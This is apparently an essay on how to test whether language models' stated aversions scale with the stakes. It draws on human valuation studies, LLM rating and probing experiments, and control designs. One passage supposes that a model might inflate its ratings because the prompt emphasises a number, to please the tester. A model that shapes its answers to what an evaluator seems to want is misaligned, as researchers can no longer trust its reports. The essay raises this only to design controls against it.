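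The most proportional answer may also not be the best one. In a discussion of the airbag results, the economist Lauraine Chestnut pointed out that the airbag removes 40 per cent of the higher starting risk and 25 per cent of the lower one, so people who think in percentages would pay 1.6 times as much for the larger reduction, not twice as much. She also suggested that the ladders, which showed many other risks, might have made the difference between the two airbags look tiny. An aid can thus change both how well people understand a quantity and what they compare it with.

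Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied people who deal with such numbers at work. The participants were 192 federal employees from 22 US agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The researchers randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the outcome of interest or only an intermediate one. They combined these into one measure, person-years of impact.

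Without help, the policymakers' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised it by 0.26. An "impact calculator", which converted a programme's total cost into an annual cost per person, raised it by 0.20, even though participants already had the figures needed to calculate this. In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, the starting elasticity was 0.21, and the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports gains of 0.25 from the side-by-side display and 0.17 from the calculator.

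Toma and Bell conclude that policymakers' preferences cannot fully explain the flat valuations, since simplifying the problem changed the answers. Consistent with this, policymakers who felt more certain of their valuations responded more to impact, as did members of the public with better numeracy. Even with the more effective aid, the policymakers' elasticity was only about 0.59. The remaining shortfall could come from preferences, difficulties that the aid did not remove, or both.

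Stating the total copying time in the prompt gives a language model the same kind of help. If the slope rises, the model probably had not worked out the total itself. It may also have inferred from the extra sentence what the tester wanted.

### Separating an aid from a hint

An aid draws attention to the quantity, and people rarely explain a number at length unless they think it matters. Displaying cost per person suggests that it is a good basis for the decision. Developers train language models to give responses that users like, so a model may raise its rating for 10,000 copies because the prompt emphasizes the number. The aid would then have created the sensitivity that the tester claims to have found.

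To deal with this objection, the tester needs a control that emphasises the number equally without describing its size. A second control can emphasise a number that should not matter. The table shows one way to do this.

| Version | Sentence added to the task description | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Copies |
| Emphasis only | "Please take careful note of the number of copies given above before you answer." | Copies |
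| Aid | "Please take careful note: the copies will fill 200 pages, with 50 on each page." | Copies, and pages to match |
| Irrelevant number | "Please take careful note of the order number given above before you answer." | Order number, with the copies fixed at 100 |

The emphasis-only sentence leaves out the numeral because repeating "10,000" would give the model a second chance to process the tokens, which might itself help it read the number.

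If the aid steepens the slope and emphasis alone does not, the model needed information about size, either because it had misread the numeral or because it could not tell whether the number was large for this kind of job. If both steepen it equally, the page count added nothing, and the model either could already read the number but wasn't using it, or was trying to please the tester. The order number helps separate these two explanations. If the model's aversion rises when the order number changes from 10 to 10,000, the model is responding to any number the prompt makes prominent, and a steeper slope with emphasis is then weak evidence about its values. If neither the aid nor the emphasis has an effect, the tester should look at valuing and answering.

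The experiments on people offer a little reassurance. Hammitt and Graham's analogy drew attention to each probability and had no effect, so prominence does not always produce sensitivity. All three of Corso and colleagues' aids came by post in a packet about the size of the risk, yet the estimated elasticities ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. But chance could easily explain that difference, and people may be less likely than a chatbot to give the answer that seems expected.

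### What each kind of answer can show

Like the 1-to-7 scale, a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 100 limits the elasticity a model can show, because the highest rating is only a hundred times the lowest. The table gives the highest elasticity a scale can show when the lowest stakes get the bottom number and the highest stakes get the top one.

| Scale | Stakes rise tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold |
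|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 to 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In practice, the limit is much lower, because few respondents start at the bottom of the scale. A model that gives 40 out of 100 to the smallest job can increase its rating by a factor of only 2.5, so its elasticity over a thousandfold rise in stakes cannot exceed 0.13. Widening the scale from 1–10 to 1–100 doesn't help if the model just multiplies its old answers by ten.

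The tester might ask for an open amount, with no upper limit, such as how many dollars, or how many minutes on a task the model prefers, would make up for the copying. The elasticity is then easy to calculate, but one enormous answer can dominate an average, so medians or logarithms work better. Removing the limit does not guarantee a steeper response, as the waterfowl offers showed.

Open amounts also depend on how the tester asks for them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a person's preferences. Some prompts asked for the most the person would pay for one flight, flat or hotel room. Others presented two priced offers and asked how far one price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If both kinds of answer come from the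 same dollar values, the difference between two maximum prices should match the answer to the direct comparison. In 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the mismatch was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

The size of the mismatch matters more here than its significance. After fitting the best single set of values, Ford and colleagues found typical errors of 2 to 6 per cent of the listed price for flights and flats, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. An answer that is 5 per cent too high at one end of a hundredfold range shifts the elasticity by a negligible 0.01, but one that is 45 per cent too high shifts it by 0.08, several times the elasticity of the waterfowl offers. An inconsistency that large could create or hide a weak response to the stakes, but not a strong one.

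Testers can avoid rating scales by asking the model to choose between options. A choice between 10 copies and 10,000 copies shows only which the model prefers, so a better method is to find the point at which its choice switches. The tester offers N copies or M minutes of some other dull task, such as sorting files, and varies M. If the answers are consistent, four well-placed choices can locate a switching point between 1 and 10,000 minutes to within a factor of two. Suppose the model switches at 5 minutes for 10 copies. For 1,000 copies, switching at 500 minutes would give an elasticity of 1, and switching at 10 minutes would give 0.15.

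This elasticity describes the model's sensitivity to copies relative to its sensitivity to minutes. If aversion to copying grows as N^a and aversion to sorting grows as M^b, the model is indifferent when the two are equal, so the switching point grows as N^(a ÷ b). A model that compresses both quantities equally will have a switching point proportional to N, however little weight it gives to larger amounts. A model with no aversion to either task could produce the same result by estimating how long the copying takes and picking the shorter job. A proportional switching point is therefore good evidence that the model read and used both numbers, but weaker evidence about the strength of its values.

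In an allocation question, the model divides something, such as 100 minutes of help, between the small job and the large one. A split in whole minutes can express a ratio of up to 99 to 1. But a model that cares a great deal about the difference may still split the time evenly out of fairness, and a model that only slightly prefers to help with the larger job may give it all the time. Allocations are more informative when the tester asks for shares in proportion to how bad each job is, though the model can then infer from the question that one job may be worse.

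### Choices and prices that disagree

Asking for a different kind of answer can reverse a preference even when all the numerals stay the same. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a poor chance of a larger prize. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

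A preregistered experiment in 2026 repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 25,920 calls to cover 28 such pairs and eight pairs in which one gamble was simply better. The prompts gave the probabilities as decimals, as fractions, or as decimals in a question about gambles that the model already owned. For each pair, the experimenter asked the model in separate calls to choose a gamble, price the safer one and price the riskier one.

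If a model chooses the safer gamble with probability c and prices it higher with probability v, then

chance that a choice and a pair of prices disagree = c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

For c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, the expected rate of disagreement is 0.59 if the answers are paired at random. Even a model with stable preferences would show some disagreement by chance, because its answers vary. But the gap between 0.8 and 0.35 means that at least 45 per cent of the pairs must disagree, however the answers are paired.

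In the decimal format, the models' choices and prices disagreed 48.4 per cent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest. The unavoidable part of this disagreement fell from 34.2 to 27.1 per cent, so more reasoning removed much of the random disagreement but less of the systematic kind. In most disagreements, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people tend to do. The models seldom contradicted themselves when one gamble was better in every respect, so they could evidently compare the numbers.

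One explanation is that a question about dollars draws attention to the dollars in the gamble, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. If so, a scope test may produce a steeper slope when the stakes and the answer have the same unit, such as minutes. The experiment cannot rule out other explanations. For example, the models may have learned the pattern from accounts of the original studies. A tester who finds a steep slope with matching units should check that it is still steep when the answer is in a different unit.

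### Flat ratings of sums that any model can read

The most direct evidence on answer formats comes from a study that used small sums of money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a simple game of chance. The models had to answer with a number from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The researchers used 20 amounts and ran each model 30 times. In the basic condition, each outcome had its own prompt, so the model saw none of the others.

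To each model's ratings they fitted a curve of the form

rating = β × amount^ρ

with separate values of β and ρ for gains and losses. The exponent ρ is the scope elasticity. Across the nine models it ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The same models also chose between gambles and sure sums drawn from the same range of amounts, as the last two columns show.

| Model | ρ, gains | ρ, losses | Took the gamble when it was worth more on average | Took it when it was worth less |
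|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 82.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 31.9% | 22.8% |

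Misreading the amounts cannot plausibly explain the flat ratings of most of these models. GPT-5 nano picked the better option almost every time, which required reading and using the amounts, yet its rating of a gain less than doubled when the gain became 60 times larger. The two Llama models and GPT-4o mini picked the better option much less often, so their choices are weaker evidence that they used the amounts properly.

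Chat training does not fully explain the flatness either. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model trained only to continue text, had an exponent of about 0.07. Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary because it comes from an earlier dataset with slightly different prompts.

GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated the outcomes in two other conditions. In one, each prompt included the earlier questions and the model's answers. In the other, the model saw all the outcomes in a single list and rated them together. The ratings below come from the fitted curves for gains.

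| Model | What the model could see | ρ | £0.20 | £1 | £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | One outcome | 0.20 | 13 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Its earlier answers | 0.56 | 4 | 11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All outcomes | 0.96 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | One outcome | 0.16 | 21 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | Its earlier answers | 0.34 | 12 | 21 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano | All outcomes | 0.98 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 18 |

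With losses included, the exponents for the full list were 0.87 to 0.98, which is close to proportional. The models, the amounts and the ends of the scale were unchanged. Marks and Vollberg found the same progression when they replaced the game with percentage changes in a share price. The exponents rose from 0.26–0.43 for single outcomes to 0.52–0.68 with earlier answers in view and 0.98–0.99 for the full list.

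The list also changed the reply from one number to many, which alone might lead a model to spread out its ratings. The condition with earlier answers is a better test of comparison because the model still gave one rating at a time, but the prompts were longer and, in the game of chance, also contained the model's earlier choices. Each model's 30 runs differed a lot in this condition, from nearly straight lines to nearly flat steps, so the averages in the table describe few individual runs well.

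The limited scale could not have forced the exponents as low as 0.01 to 0.37, because whole-number ratings from 1 to 50 allow a fiftyfold ratio, and so an elasticity of up to 0.96 over this range of amounts. But some models rated small gains so high that there was little or no room to rate larger gains higher. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest possible rating to gains of £6 or more, and GPT-4o mini rated even a £1 gain at about 48. Marks and Vollberg add that a symmetrical scale cannot explain why eight of the nine models had a larger β for gains than for losses. They suggest repeating the test with a wider or unlimited scale, and with reference outcomes at its two ends, but had not done so.

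### Missing reference points

Someone who sees only "you win £12" can't tell whether £12 is the top prize or a consolation prize. The psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed in 1996 that some attributes are hard to evaluate in this way. People may understand a figure and still not know how good it is until they see another option, so they give it little weight when judging one option alone and more when comparing options. This would explain why the side-by-side display helped Toma and Bell's policymakers, and Marks and Vollberg also draw a parallel between Hsee's idea and their own results.

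Evaluability problems can involve more than one of the three stages. The model reads the number correctly but may be unable to attach a value to it, or may not know which point on the scale matches that value. In either case, a model could care more about larger stakes and still rate large and small stakes the same. This problem is more likely with a job of 10,000 copies than with £12, because people often write about how they feel about sums of money but rarely about how they feel about thousands of copied addresses.

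A lack of reference points only partly explains the money ratings. A model that kept the upper part of the scale for lottery wins would rate both £0.20 and £12 close to zero. According to the fitted curves, the nine models instead rated a gain of £0.20 between about 9 and 46, and most of them put £12 above 30. Their ratings seem to reflect a strong response to winning anything at all, plus a little for the amount. The flat part of the ratings may then describe happiness accurately, since a person who finds £12 is not sixty times as pleased as one who finds 20p. Happiness about a sum differs from the sum's worth, so a scope test has to specify which one it measures.

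Grok 4.3's ratings of monetary gains had an elasticity of 0.11, yet it took the gamble with the higher average payoff 97 per cent of the time. These models produce low elasticities when they rate amounts in isolation, even amounts that strongly affect their choices. In welfare research, if a model's stated aversion to copying has an elasticity of 0.1 when it rates each job in a separate conversation, that is therefore only weak evidence that the number of copies doesn't matter to it. A task with a known correct value can measure more exactly how much isolated ratings compress differences in amount.

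A steeper slope when all the stakes are shown together is not enough to show a sense of value, because the two models in the table reached near-proportional ratings in different ways that don't require one. Kimi K2.5 gave the smallest gain a 1 and the largest a 50, as if it had stretched the list to fit the scale. GPT-5 nano's ratings were not far above the amounts themselves, and a model that rates £8 as 8 is close to copying. This was the only condition in which the researchers' check for ratings that merely repeated the stated amount flagged more than a negligible number of answers, though removing those answers did not change the overall conclusions.

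Changing the range of the list can reveal whether a model is filling the scale. The tester puts 100 copies in one list that runs from 1 to 100 and in another that runs from 1 to 10,000. If the rating for 100 copies falls from 50 to about 1, the list has determined the rating. Alternatively, the tester can give a fixed reference point, stating in the prompt that sorting files for an hour counts as 20, then asking about a single copying job with no upper limit on the answer. This gives the model something to compare the job with, without revealing the range of the stakes. A slope that appears in lists but disappears with a fixed reference point and an open scale probably comes from the list.

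## Running the same numbers with a known value

A flat rating is easier to interpret when the tester knows how the same model answers a question with a known correct value. A known-value task keeps the numbers, layout and answer format of the scope test but fixes what each unit is worth. Suppose a model in a scope test has to rate its dislike of copying an address 10 times or 10,000 times. In the known-value version, the two jobs are the same, but the model is told that each copy costs a charity 3 cents and has to rate the total cost on the same scale. The larger job costs a thousand times as much whatever the model's attitude to copying, so any flatness in these ratings comes from how the model reads the question or gives its answer.

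### Estimating how steeply value rises

The scope elasticity is the product of the elasticities of reading, valuing and answering. In the known-value task, value is proportional to quantity by definition, so the valuing elasticity is 1 and the product contains only reading and answering. If those two stages work alike in both tasks, dividing one result by the other leaves the missing term:

valuing elasticity = scope elasticity ÷ known-value elasticity

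The table shows this calculation for a scope elasticity of 0.15 and two invented controls, with an assumed standard error of 0.05 on every measured elasticity.

| Known-value elasticity | Valuing elasticity | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.25 to 1.73 |

In the first row, the model reads the numbers and expresses the differences almost perfectly when their worth is known, so most of the flatness in the scope test comes from how the model values the stakes. In the second row, the model's value may rise almost in proportion to the stakes, even though the scope test looked nearly flat.

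The second estimate is much less certain because the errors of both measurements feed into it. For independent measurements, the relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

standard error ≈ 0.75 × √((0.05 ÷ 0.15)² + (0.05 ÷ 0.20)²) = 0.75 × 0.417 = 0.31

The interval is lopsided because the denominator is the known-value elasticity, which is small, so a small error in it changes the result a lot. The intervals in the table come from Fieller's method, which allows for this. If the known-value elasticity fell below about 0.10 with the same standard error, a denominator of zero would be consistent with the data and the interval would have no finite limits. Cutting the error on the estimate of 0.75 from 0.31 to 0.10 would take about ten times as many answers in each task.

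A low known-value elasticity need not mean that the model reads numbers badly, because the rating scale also limits elasticity. When the stakes rise a thousandfold on a 1-to-7 scale, a model that starts at 2 can reach an elasticity of at most 0.18, while one that starts at 5 can reach at most 0.05. If the control starts at 2 and the scope test at 5, the control has far more room to rise, so dividing the scope test's elasticity by the control's will understate the valuing elasticity. The tester should therefore adjust the cost per copy until the smallest job gets about the same rating in both tasks.

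### Lotteries without risk

Economists have used a similar control on people. Oprea's *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) examines two well-known patterns in how people value lotteries. The first is the fourfold pattern, in which people tend to overvalue a small chance of a gain and undervalue a large one, and do the reverse with losses. The second is loss aversion, in which people tend to refuse favourable bets that could lose them money. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes both, and many economists have attributed them to people's tastes for risk and loss. Oprea suspected that they might instead arise because people find it hard to work out what a lottery is worth.

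He described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and ten were empty. The lottery paid the contents of one random box. Its "deterministic mirror" paid the total in the same boxes divided by 100, which was always $22.50. A dislike of risk could explain a low price for the lottery, but any price for the mirror other than $22.50 was a mistake.

Participants priced the boxes by choosing, on each row of a list, between the boxes and a sure sum that rose by a dollar a row. The 184 people in the main experiment valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. The fourfold pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People whose prices for lotteries were further from the average payout also tended to give prices further from it for mirrors (correlation 0.68).

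The mirrors are relevant to testing language models because they show compression in a task where values can't cause it. Going from ten full boxes to 90 raises the correct price ninefold, from $2.50 to $22.50. Someone who offered $5 for ten full boxes and $18 for 90 would have an elasticity of 0.58 instead of the correct 1.

Oprea found much the same errors when he made the sums easier by using four boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, a prize of $20 instead of $25. Among 113 students with five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern was 82 per cent as strong in the riskless mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong. When Oprea changed the answer format by replacing the lists with another standard pricing method, valuations changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk. A control that uses a different answer format from the scope test could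 therefore give badly misleading results.

### The dispute over confused participants

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and concluded that a confusing design had produced the result. They found that 75 per cent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25 per cent largely priced mirrors correctly and priced lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

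Uri Simonsohn's account on the research blog Data Colada also examines whether participants' prices were coherent, a check that does not depend on those questions. About 21 per cent of participants gave incoherent prices, such as paying more for a 10 per cent share of $25 than for a 90 per cent share, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies of lotteries. Even participants who made no comprehension errors were incoherent 12.4 per cent of the time.

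Confusion can look just like compression. Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25, a fifth of participants click at random, and everyone else gives the correct price. The random answers average $12.50 regardless of what is in the boxes. They raise the mean price of the $2.50 mirror to $4.50 and lower the mean price of the $22.50 mirror to $20.50. The elasticity falls from 1 to 0.69, although the median prices stay correct.

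Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the mean prices of mirrors still departed from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory, and about three-quarters of individual pricing errors went in the same direction. He also argues that the comprehension questions were meant to teach. Participants could try again until they were right, and the share making a mistake on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 12 per cent of all errors both occurred on the final question and fitted the theory that people had mistaken the mirror for a lottery.

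The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems, since a random click on a list from $0 to $25 would overshoot $2.50 nine times out of ten. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors has the same weakness, because people who answer carelessly in one task may well do so in the other. But the improvement over the questions suggests that many of the 75 per cent had learned the payment rule by the time they gave prices, and a median can hide a large minority who make the same mistake. Experiments with simpler choices have also produced conflicting results. Simonsohn describes one by George Wu, a co-author of his, in which people choosing between two options treated mirrors and lotteries quite differently, while Oprea's 2024 paper cites a follow-up by Vieider that found nearly identical choices. The mirrors show that people can compress values even when no preference explains it,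 but it is still unclear how much of their behaviour with real lotteries this accounts for.

Oprea also denies assuming that mirrors and lotteries are equally hard. He expects the rate of mistakes in mirrors to change with the wording. For example, telling people the average payout would help them much more with mirrors, where it is the answer, than with lotteries, where they would still have to decide what the risk is worth. His argument can still hold despite this difference because it rests on the direction of the errors and on the correlation between tasks. But the division used above treats the losses in the control and the scope test as equal. If the control is harder, its elasticity is too low, and dividing by it makes the model appear to value larger stakes more than it does. An easier control has the opposite effect.

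A tester can guard against some of this before calculating anything. The tester should ask the model, in separate conversations, for the cost of one copy and of 50, to check that it has understood the rule. The tester should also count how often the model rates a larger job as less costly than a smaller one in the control, and as less unpleasant in the scope test. A much higher count in the control suggests that the control's wording is confusing. Finally, the tester should plot all the repeated answers and report medians as well as means. A model that answers correctly four times in five and otherwise picks the middle of the scale has a different problem from one that compresses every answer, but the two may have the same average.

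### Three ways to fix the value

Each of these versions fixes the value in a different way.

| Version | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated price | "Each copy costs the charity 3 cents." | Invites the model to multiply |
| Assigned character | "Mara minds every copy exactly as much as the one before." | The model may play Mara imperfectly |
| Value tracked elsewhere | Sums of money that the model handles well in gambles | The tester has to infer the value from other choices |

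When the control states a price, the final question should ask how large the cost is. The price fixes what the job costs but not how anyone should feel about it, and feelings about a sum need not grow in proportion to it, as with Marks and Vollberg's happiness ratings. If the control asks "How unhappy would this cost make you?", the value is no longer known.

The character version is closer to the scope test because both are about dislike. The model rates each job on Mara's behalf, and by her preference 10,000 copies are a thousand times as bad as ten. The prompt should give only the rule, because including "a thousand times as bad" would give the model the result of the comparison.

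The last version uses a quantity that the model already values in a known way. For example, the model might choose between a sure £3 and an even chance of £9 or nothing. The gamble is worth £4.50 on average, but a model whose value for money rose only with its square root would turn it down. A model that reliably accepts such gambles, and rejects those worth less on average than the sure sum, is treating the value of money as roughly proportional to the amount over that range. The tester can then ask the model to rate the same sums in the scope test's answer format. This is the most natural of the three controls because no instruction tells the model how to value each pound. However, the model may calculate an average payout when it chooses but not when it rates a single amount.

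### How faithfully models carry an assigned preference

The character version depends on the model adopting the preference it is given. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this with three mid-sized models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The researchers wrote 24 preference profiles, which differed in how much the character cared about its own money, a partner's money, equality between the two and the environment. The instructions described the balance in words, without numerical weights. One profile put no weight on anything, which left 23 with preferences the researchers could try to recover.

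The models played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy was given in the prompt. In one, players paid into a fund that benefited both of them. In another, they paid to avert a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. Each game lasted up to five rounds, and in each round the model chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

Abels and colleagues had to separate preferences from mistakes because the same move can come from either. A model might contribute little because its character doesn't care about the partner, or because it has overlooked a benefit in a later round. Their statistical model therefore estimated the preference weights together with five features of decision-making:

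- how closely choices follow the calculated value of each move
- how heavily the player discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only one round ahead
- whether it tends to repeat its last move
- how often it chooses at random

The estimated weights correlated well with the targets overall, at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in a separate set of 15 one-off choice tasks. For extreme preferences, the estimates were very close to the targets. Characters told to care only about reducing inequality had an average weight of 0.98 in the games, against a target of 1, and those told to care only about increasing it had −0.99, against −1.

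Moderate preferences showed up less clearly in the results. A target of −0.5 on the same scale produced an average of −0.27. For money, targets of one-third and one-half produced averages of 0.471 and 0.484, so a 50 per cent difference between the instructions shrank to about 3 per cent. Those averages combine profiles that also differed in other respects, so they don't prove that the models confused any particular pair of profiles. Results also varied by game. Characters told to care only about the environment had an average weight of 0.985 in the game about averting a loss and 0.423 in the one about a shared resource.

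Some of these shortfalls probably reflect the models' behavior, not just estimation error. When Abels and colleagues fixed the weights at their targets and fitted only the decision-making features, the statistical model was worse at predicting choices left out of the fit. They caution, though, that fitting the weights and decision-making features together does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. They also used only one wording for each profile.

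*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) shows how hard that division can be with a realistic amount of data. Its method gave a precise estimate of how closely an agent's choices follow its expected utility, but revealed little about the beliefs and utilities behind them. Adding choices that did not depend on the agent's beliefs should in principle have identified the utilities, but for the same number of choices it narrowed their intervals by less than 1 per cent. Because a control that is sound in theory can still add little, the tester should simulate the whole analysis beforehand to see how many answers it needs.

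None of the profiles tested scope elasticity. Abels and colleagues varied how much a character cared about each kind of outcome, and their formula assumed that an outcome's value rose in proportion to its amount. Their results still give reason to doubt that a model told to give every copy equal weight will do so exactly. If the character's valuing elasticity is 0.8, the valuing elasticity in the scope test is 0.8 times the calculated ratio, and the earlier estimate of 0.75 falls to 0.60. Running several characters, each with several wordings, would show how much this matters.

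### When the control is easier than the test

A stated price creates a more serious problem. "Each copy costs 3 cents" prompts the model to multiply, which forces it to use the number. "How much would you dislike this?" doesn't call for a calculation, so the model may register the number only vaguely or ignore it. The control can therefore overstate how well the model used the number in the scope test.

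Suppose a model's valuing elasticity is 1 and its answering elasticity is 0.5, but in the scope test it registers the number so vaguely that its reading elasticity is 0.3. Its scope elasticity is then 0.3 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.15. In the control, the model multiplies, so its reading elasticity rises to 1 and its known-value elasticity is 0.5. Dividing 0.15 by 0.5 gives an estimated valuing elasticity of 0.3, so the model appears to care only weakly about the stakes even though it values them in full proportion.

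If the tester can see the model's reasoning, it may show the multiplication. If it doesn't, the model may still have multiplied, because a product as simple as 3 × 10,000 needs no written working. Changing the price is a better test. At $1 a copy, the model only has to repeat the number of copies, while at 37 cents it has to multiply. The correct elasticity is 1 at both prices, so if the answers become flatter or more erratic at 37 cents, the model is probably calculating. With an open answer format, exact products such as $3,700 for 10,000 copies clearly show that it is.

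Comparing the price with the character shows how much the calculation affects the result. Like the price, Mara's preference makes value proportional to quantity, but it gives no number to multiply by. If the known-value elasticity is 0.50 with a price and 0.16 with Mara, a scope elasticity of 0.15 implies a valuing elasticity of 0.30 using the price control and 0.94 using the Mara control. A gap that large means the two controls do not engage the same process, so the tester should report both figures instead of averaging them. The Mara figure is probably closer to the truth if the scope test also asks about dislike and there is evidence that the model plays her accurately.

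If both prompts begin with the same description of the job, including the number of copies, and only then introduce the price, the character or the plain question about dislike, the model initially processes the number identically in both, because words that come after a numeral cannot change the hidden states at the numeral itself. The model can still use that information differently later in each prompt.

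The tester can also check whether the division recovers preferences other than a proportional one. The model plays two more characters, one to whom 100 times as many copies feel ten times as bad (a valuing elasticity of 0.5) and one who doesn't care how many copies there are (an elasticity of 0). If the original Mara's ratings have an elasticity of 0.20, these characters' ratings should have elasticities of about 0.10 and 0. A flat fee of $50 for the whole job allows a similar check, because it should get the same rating for ten copies as for 10,000.

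If all three characters produce an elasticity of 0.20, the model's ratings depend on the numeral rather than the character's preference, and the control provides no evidence about value. The indifferent character also serves as a check on the original result. If its ratings rise with an elasticity of 0.15, the same as in the scope test, then even the slight rise in the model's own ratings may come from a tendency to give bigger numbers higher scores.

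## Looking for the number inside the model

Comprehension tests, changes of notation and known-value tasks all rely on a model's answers. They can show whether a number affected the answer, but they give only indirect evidence of where the model lost it. A tester with access to the hidden states can look at the steps between the prompt and the answer. If one probe recovers 10,000 from the hidden state at the numeral, but another can't recover it at the point where the model gives its rating, the model probably read the number and lost it afterwards.

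### Sizes that models encode but cannot state

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, by Yuchi, Du and Eisner, found that a model can encode the size of a number and still answer a simple question about it incorrectly. The evidence comes from the mixed-notation comparisons described earlier, such as 5.7 × 10² against 580. The researchers generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits, using 8,000 to train probes and 1,600 to test them.

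The researchers trained a linear probe at the last token of each numeral to predict the base-2 logarithm of the number. They trained another at the last token of the question to predict which number was larger. For Mistral-7B, the best size probe had a median error of about 2.3 per cent, so its estimate for 570 would fall between 557 and 583 about half the time.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the models themselves, from the probes that picked the larger number, and from the models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Guessing would give 50%.

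| Model | Model's answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | After fine-tuning that also trained the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
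| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The researchers could not probe GPT-4.1, which did much better on these questions, because its hidden states are not public.

Some of the gap in accuracy between the probes and the models' answers comes from how the researchers asked. A probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model saw one worked example. Llama-2 always chose whichever position had held the correct answer in that example, so its score is weak evidence of how well it understands numbers. All the models did better with more examples, although the small ones still guessed when the numbers were within about 7 per cent of each other. The models' accuracy also generally fell as the numbers became longer or larger, while the probes' accuracy did not. A scope test may have the same problem, because its high stakes usually have more digits than its low ones.

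The probes' scores may also overstate what the models had worked out. If a hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can compare them by subtracting one from the other, even if the model had not. In four of the seven models, however, the probe that picked the larger number did much better on close pairs than a comparison of the predicted sizes. Yuchi, Du and Eisner suggest that these models had made the comparison internally. Whether the model or the probe makes the comparison matters less in a scope test, where the prompt usually contains only one quantity.

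Ordinary fine-tuning on the 8,000 pairs raised the average score from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent. When the training also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could tell which number was larger, the average rose to 94.8 per cent. The gains were uneven, with Llama-2 getting only two more of the 1,600 questions right and Llama-3.1 getting ten fewer. The researchers conclude that better internal representations lead to better answers. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not change the hidden states while a model was answering, which would have been a more direct test.

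The size probes did much worse on numbers in scientific papers. The median error was 19 per cent, and the best probe explained only 51 per cent of the variation in log size. An error of 19 per cent would not matter when stakes differ tenfold, but the unexplained variation suggests that some predictions were much further off. The probes transferred badly between notations. One trained on decimals explained 56 per cent of the variation for scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34 per cent for decimals. A tester should therefore train the probe on the wording of the scope test itself.

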